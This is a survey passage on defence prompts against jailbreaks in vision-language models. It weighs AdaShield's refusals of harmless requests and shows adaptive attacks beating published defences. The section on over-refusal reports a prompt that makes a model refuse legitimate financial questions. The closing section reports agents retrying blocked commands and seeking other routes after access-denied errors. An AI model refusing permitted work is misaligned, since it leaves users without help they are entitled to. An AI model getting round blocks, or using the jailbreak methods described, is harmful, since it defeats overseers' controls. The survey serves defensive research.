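AdaShield-S includes a sentence telling the model to carry out harmless instructions normally. When Wang and colleagues removed it, CogVLM's MM-Vet score fell from 45.9 to 14.3, and LLaVA-1.5's from 35.2 to 29.8. Even with the sentence, CogVLM scored 4.1 points lower than with no defence. FigStep's prompt, which has no instruction for safe pictures, almost halved CogVLM's score.

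A lower MM-Vet score could mean that the model refused some questions or that it answered them worse, since a paragraph of warnings could distract it from a task such as arithmetic. MiniGPT-v2's score of 1.4 probably means that it refused nearly every question.

AdaShield-A avoided almost all of this loss, and scored slightly higher than the undefended CogVLM. But this result is weak evidence of how the refined prompts affect harmless requests. MM-Vet's questions look nothing like the stored attacks, so the method presumably classified most of them as harmless and added no prompt. MTMCS-Bench describes the same step as a way to avoid unnecessary caution.

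Wang and colleagues report no test on harmless inputs that resemble the attacks, which would be a harder test. FigStep sends the same typed text with every picture, so half of the comparison vector is identical for all of its attacks. A harmless picture with writing in it, such as a list of steps for baking bread, might closely match a stored attack if the user typed similar text. If the method recognises the format of the attack and not the harm in it, it would do very well on both of their benchmarks and still refuse harmless requests like this one.

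Some of the refined prompts would also, by design, make the model refuse legitimate questions. One prompt in the paper tells the model to apologise and decline to give any suggestion on a financial subject, because it isn't an economist. The benchmark counts that refusal as a success, and MM-Vet wouldn't detect the problem unless its questions asked for financial advice.

### When the cost is worth paying

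Whether a defence prompt is worth using depends on the share of requests that are harmful, which neither the ASR nor the MM-Vet score takes into account. In an invented example, a defence prompt cuts the ASR from 40% to 10% but raises the share of harmless requests refused from 2% to 6%. Two services use this prompt, and each handles 100,000 requests. The first is a general assistant, where 0.1% of requests are harmful. The second handles only accounts already under suspicion, and 20% of its requests are harmful.

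| Invented example, per 100,000 requests | 0.1% harmful | 20% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 100 | 20,000 |
| Harmful answers without the prompt | 40 | 8,000 |
| Harmful answers with the prompt | 10 | 2,000 |
| Harmful answers prevented | 30 | 6,000 |
| Extra harmless requests refused | 3,996 | 3,200 |
| Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented | 133 | about 0.5 |

The last row follows from a short formula. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, a the drop in ASR and r the rise in refusals of harmless requests, then the number of extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented is

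( (1 − h) / h ) × ( r / a )

In this example, r / a is 0.04 / 0.30, or about 0.13, for both services. The first factor is 999 for the general assistant and 4 for the other service, so the same prompt has about 250 times as much downside per harmful answer prevented on the general assistant as on the other service.

Whether to use the prompt also depends on how much harm it prevents. A developer might accept annoying 133 users to prevent one set of instructions for a serious weapon, but not to prevent one rude joke. Many of the 133 could get their answer by rephrasing, though the attacker could rephrase too. If most of the 30 prevented answers were like MiniGPT-v2's replies to FigStep, which rarely addressed the request, the prompt would have prevented almost no harm.

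The calculation explains why adding a defence prompt only to suspicious inputs is appealing, since this lowers r without necessarily lowering a. It also suggests starting from the rate of wrongful refusals that users will tolerate. *Enhanced MLLM Black-Box Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* takes this approach with another defence, JailGuard, which detects attacks instead of adding instructions. The paper sets a limit on the share of harmless inputs that the detector may wrongly reject, and uses a small set of examples to choose a detection threshold that fits this limit.

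However, a small set of harmless examples can't guarantee a low false rejection rate. If none of 20 examples were falsely rejected, the true rate could still be 14%, or almost 14,000 refusals on the general assistant in the invented example. The zero successes in SASP's ablation have the same limitation. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless examples with no false rejections, including the kinds of picture that look suspicious.

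## Attackers who adapt to the defence prompt

AdaShield and most other defence prompts got their low attack success rates (ASR) against attacks written before the test began, so the results show that the prompts stop those particular attacks. But an attacker on a live service can keep trying after the first refusal. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the defence in place.

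A defence prompt can have a low ASR against fixed attacks and still have a serious weakness. If it blocks 99% of the wordings an attacker might use, a test on a random sample of them would give an ASR of about 1%. But an attacker who tries 300 wordings at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts.

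Like GPTFuzzer, an attacker can adapt to a defence prompt without reading it, because the refusals show which attempts failed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn, so a test that stopped there would have made every defender look almost perfectly safe.

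### Three defence prompts and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the 12 are defence prompts. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on its task. RPO uses an optimisation program to find a prompt that blocks a set of known and newly generated attacks.

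Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, all of which worked in a loop like SASP's and learned from earlier attempts:

- A gradient-based attacker calculates from the target's internal values which changes would help, so it needs access to the model itself.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a model whose own parameters change as it learns which attacks score well.
- A search-based attacker uses a model to rewrite the best earlier attempts.
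- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching mainly protect against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks such as managing messages and travel while reading text that may contain an attacker's instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks had an ASR as low as 1%, but the search-based attack had an ASR of more than 95% against both defences. The search-based attack ran on 80 cases, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a large difference.

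People also got past both prompts, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show which prompt is weaker. The competitors didn't know whether a defence was in place, which suggests that watching the agent's behaviour was enough to get past one. However, they could see its reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which users of a finished product often can't.

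The result for RPO is more relevant to jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the gradient-based attack had an ASR of 96% and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence, and its score depended partly on the probabilities the target assigned to a harmful reply, which many commercial services don't reveal.

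The attacker also had up to 160 attempts at each request, in 32 sessions of five. If one success is enough and each attempt has an independent 2% chance, an attacker that learns nothing will still succeed on 96% of requests. The 98% therefore can't show how much the attacker learned about RPO. In another experiment, against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker failed almost completely at first and then improved sharply within a few rounds, which is better evidence of learning. Whether an attacker learns or just keeps trying may not matter much to a developer, since a persistent attacker gets through either way.

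Nasr and colleagues also measured how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. They tested MELON, which runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request to check whether outside text is controlling the model. The search-based attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON, and still succeeded 76% of the time with none.

All of these benchmarks use only text. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets to test whether each defence could fail, not how much work it took, so their results provide little evidence on whether a defence prompt slows an attacker down. Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with an attack success rate consistently above 50%.

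### Adaptive attacks with pictures

*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing AdaShield against an adaptive attacker. Its method, MAMJ, improves the attacking model's written instructions and then trains the model, using GPT-4o's replies as feedback. The paper compares MAMJ with two other methods, VisCo and IDEATOR, which revise each attack over several rounds but don't train the attacking model.

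The table shows results on MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions. An attack counts as successful if a judge rates the reply at least 4 out of 5 for harm. AdaShield and VLMGuard-R1 modify the prompt, while Llama-Guard-4 and LlavaGuard are separate classifiers that a harmful reply must also pass.

| Attack on GPT-4o | No defence | AdaShield | VLMGuard-R1 | Llama-Guard-4 | LlavaGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
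| VisCo (4 rounds) | 54.2% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 39.6% | 44.2% |
| IDEATOR (3 rounds) | 61.9% | 48.0% | 42.7% | 41.1% | 49.6% |
| MAMJ (2 rounds) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 49.2% | 54.2% | 64.2% |

AdaShield lowered the success of all three attacks, but each still worked on at least 39% of the questions. Three fixed image attacks succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time on GPT-4o with no added defence. Some of that gap comes from the extra rounds, but the choice of attacker still affected the result more than the defence prompt did.

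AdaShield weakened MAMJ, the trained attacker, the most. In MM-SafetyBench's eight plainly harmful categories, it cut MAMJ's average attack success rate from 87% to 54% and IDEATOR's from 72% to 54%, eliminating the advantage MAMJ had gained from training.

One explanation is that MAMJ had learned tactics that worked on an undefended GPT-4o but failed once the defence prompt changed the model's behaviour. Cui and colleagues didn't retrain MAMJ with AdaShield in place, so it could adapt only by reacting to refusals for one more round on each question. An attacker trained against AdaShield would probably do better than 52.7%, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

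Attackers also have to adapt their use of images. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models*, found that simply adding images to a conversation could make an attack easier to defend against, because an openly harmful image made the model more cautious. Their attack chose between text and images at each turn based on the model's responses, and raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 15% to 30% over earlier methods on four models, including GPT-4o mini.

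### Defence language inside an attack

The wording of a defence prompt may itself help an attacker. In *Defense-to-Attack*, Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025) describe Defense2Attack, an attack that puts weak defensive language in the user's message. They report an attack success rate of about 80% on open vision-language models and about 50% on a commercial one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a single attempt per request.

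| Target, on MM-SafetyBench | Plain request | Defense2Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.7% | 82.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.0% | 79.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 12.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.2% | 50% to 57% |

The range for Gemini comes from three versions of the attack image, each developed on one of the open models. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. On a small set of harmful instructions, the attack did no better against MiniGPT-4 than the plain request did, and both scored 22.5%.

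Defense2Attack combines a modified image, a rewritten text and a generated ending. The rewritten text contains the defensive language. When Zhao and colleagues used it alone, the attack success rate was over 60% on the open models and over 40% on Gemini, so the rewriting accounts for much of the effect.

But that doesn't isolate the effect of the defensive wording, because GPT-4o also reasoned about how to disguise each request's purpose when rewriting it to fit the template. A capable model could probably have written a more persuasive request without any defensive language. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues would have needed a second set of requests that GPT-4o disguised just as carefully in neutral wording. They report no such control, though Ye and colleagues ran a similar one for attacks that imitate a trusted role.

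The scores may also be too high, because GPT-4o both judged the final replies and supplied the reward for training the part that generates the ending.

SASP was based on a related idea, that text resembling a system prompt would get past a model's restrictions. Defense2Attack loosely fits that idea, but its attackers couldn't see the target's system prompt, so any benefit came from generic safety language rather than a leak. If the wording does help, hiding a defence prompt won't prevent this kind of attack, because anyone can write sentences about safety.

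The experiment suggests that developers shouldn't treat safety language from a user as a sign that the request is safe. It isn't evidence against putting safety rules in the system prompt, because the defensive language was in the attacker's message and the researchers don't report adding a defence prompt to any target.

### What a defence prompt costs the attacker

A defence prompt can be worth having even if a determined attacker can defeat it. It takes minutes to add and needs no further training of the model. Many people who try to misuse a chatbot will copy an old jailbreak, try it once or twice and give up. The fixed-attack tests are a reasonable guide to how a prompt performs against these people.

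How well the defence prompt deters more persistent attackers depends on how many extra attempts it forces them to make. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows with repetition. They sent models random variations of each harmful request until one worked, and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of requests asked once in plain text, 41% after 100 varied attempts and 78% after 10,000. When the requests were written in images, 7,200 attempts drew harmful replies to 33% of them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% from GPT-4o.

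They found that the ASR after N attempts roughly follows

−ln(ASR) = a N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. For text requests to GPT-4o, the ASR was 50% after 100 attempts and 89% after 10,000. The left side of the formula therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.12 as N grows a hundredfold, which gives a value of about 0.39 for b.

From this we can estimate how much a defence prompt would cost such an attacker. If a prompt halved the ASR after 100 attempts, from 50% to 25%, the left side of the equation would double, from 0.69 to 1.39. To get back to 50%, the attacker would have to increase N by a factor of 2^(1/0.39), or about 6. The first 100 attempts cost about $9, so 600 would cost about $54. That is about $45 more, for a prompt that would look very effective in an ordinary test. The estimate assumes that the prompt changes a but not b, which Hughes and colleagues didn't test.

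The number of attempts may matter more than the money they cost. A developer who monitors accounts is more likely to notice someone who makes 600 forbidden requests than someone who makes 100, and can block the account before any request works. A defence prompt is therefore more useful on a monitored service than on a model the attacker has downloaded, where nobody is watching and the attacker can delete the prompt.

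Prompts can also prevent mistakes when nobody is attacking. OpenAI tested whether its models cause unintended harm in simulated workplaces, with and without written instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation. The instructions cut the share of runs that ended badly from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut its unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with such actions, which left much less for the instructions to prevent.

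### Safety training and classifiers

A model trained to resist a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as a defence prompt. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an ASR of 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% against the search-based attack of Nasr and colleagues.

Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, made repeated random attempts less effective but didn't stop an attacker that learned. The random variations of Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 94% of requests against an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and on 52% against a similar model with Circuit Breakers. The reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues had an ASR of 100% on the same benchmark.

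Nasr and colleagues recommend training against attacks that a program keeps optimising as the model trains, which is how OpenAI uses GPT-Red. OpenAI's best published results are for GPT-6 Astra, which resisted 99.99% of attacks in tests of whether users could override higher-ranking instructions. Resistance to malicious instructions in outside text rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

OpenAI uses the GPT-Red approach for both training and these tests, so the figures partly measure how well Astra resists a kind of attack it was trained on. The figures are also rates for a single attempt. At 0.21%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

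Astra did less well in an outside test, which used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the attacks dated from earlier in 2026 and nobody had adapted them to Astra.

OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreak attackers that converse with the model and change their strategy after each reply. It kept these attackers out of Astra's training, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no harmful help in any of n attempts. This is a much harder standard than the average over a fixed list, and Astra did better on it than earlier models. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the finished product.

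Classifiers check the user's input or the model's output separately from the model, so a jailbreak has to get past the classifier as well as the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers designed to detect prompt injection. The search-based attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see each classifier's confidence score, which a real service would probably hide. But human attackers also got past them, with 123 successful attacks in the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues still think such filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and much the same argument applies to defence prompts.

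In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, classifiers also did no better than prompts. Against MAMJ, the two prompt-level defences allowed 49% and 53% of attacks, and the two classifiers allowed 54% and 64%. But those are small public classifiers, and the large developers' own systems are more elaborate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals, classifiers that cover the whole system, and later checks that find and stop misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

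The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of these combined safeguards before release. It usually reports how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, which measures effort more directly than an ASR does. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

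The results in 2026 were similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

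Six hours of expert work is an obstacle for a casual user but a small one for a criminal group, which can reuse the jailbreak until the developer blocks it. If the group uses it for 100 requests, the work comes to less than four minutes per request. The time may also fall as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

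Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to developers' investment in a few high-risk areas. The hours that AISI reports for cyberattacks may therefore not apply to a request to identify a stranger in a photograph.

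### Limits enforced by software

Ordinary software can enforce some limits whatever the model outputs, as in OWASP's example of a bank's transaction limit. In August 2026, while preparing Astra, OpenAI announced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and closed environments for running code. It gave no measurements of how well these limits work.

OpenAI's tests of how models react to such limits show why the limits' configuration matters. In one test, after a reviewing system blocked an agent's command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again. It exploited gaps in the system's poor configuration in 0.3% of runs, while Astra did neither.

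In another test, where the models met an ordinary barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for another way to complete the forbidden task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these cases were low-stakes and that its other controls would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. But neither test involved an attacker, so a developer who only tells a model to respect a limit is relying on behaviour that can fail even without one.

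Software limits work best when the harm is an action, such as a payment or a deleted file. They are much harder to apply when the harm is the answer itself, because recognising a harmful answer again requires a classifier. The celebrity photographs in the SASP experiment are a partial exception. A program that blurred every face before the model received the picture would have defeated those jailbreaks however well they were written, but it would also have stopped the model from describing a friend's expression to a blind user.
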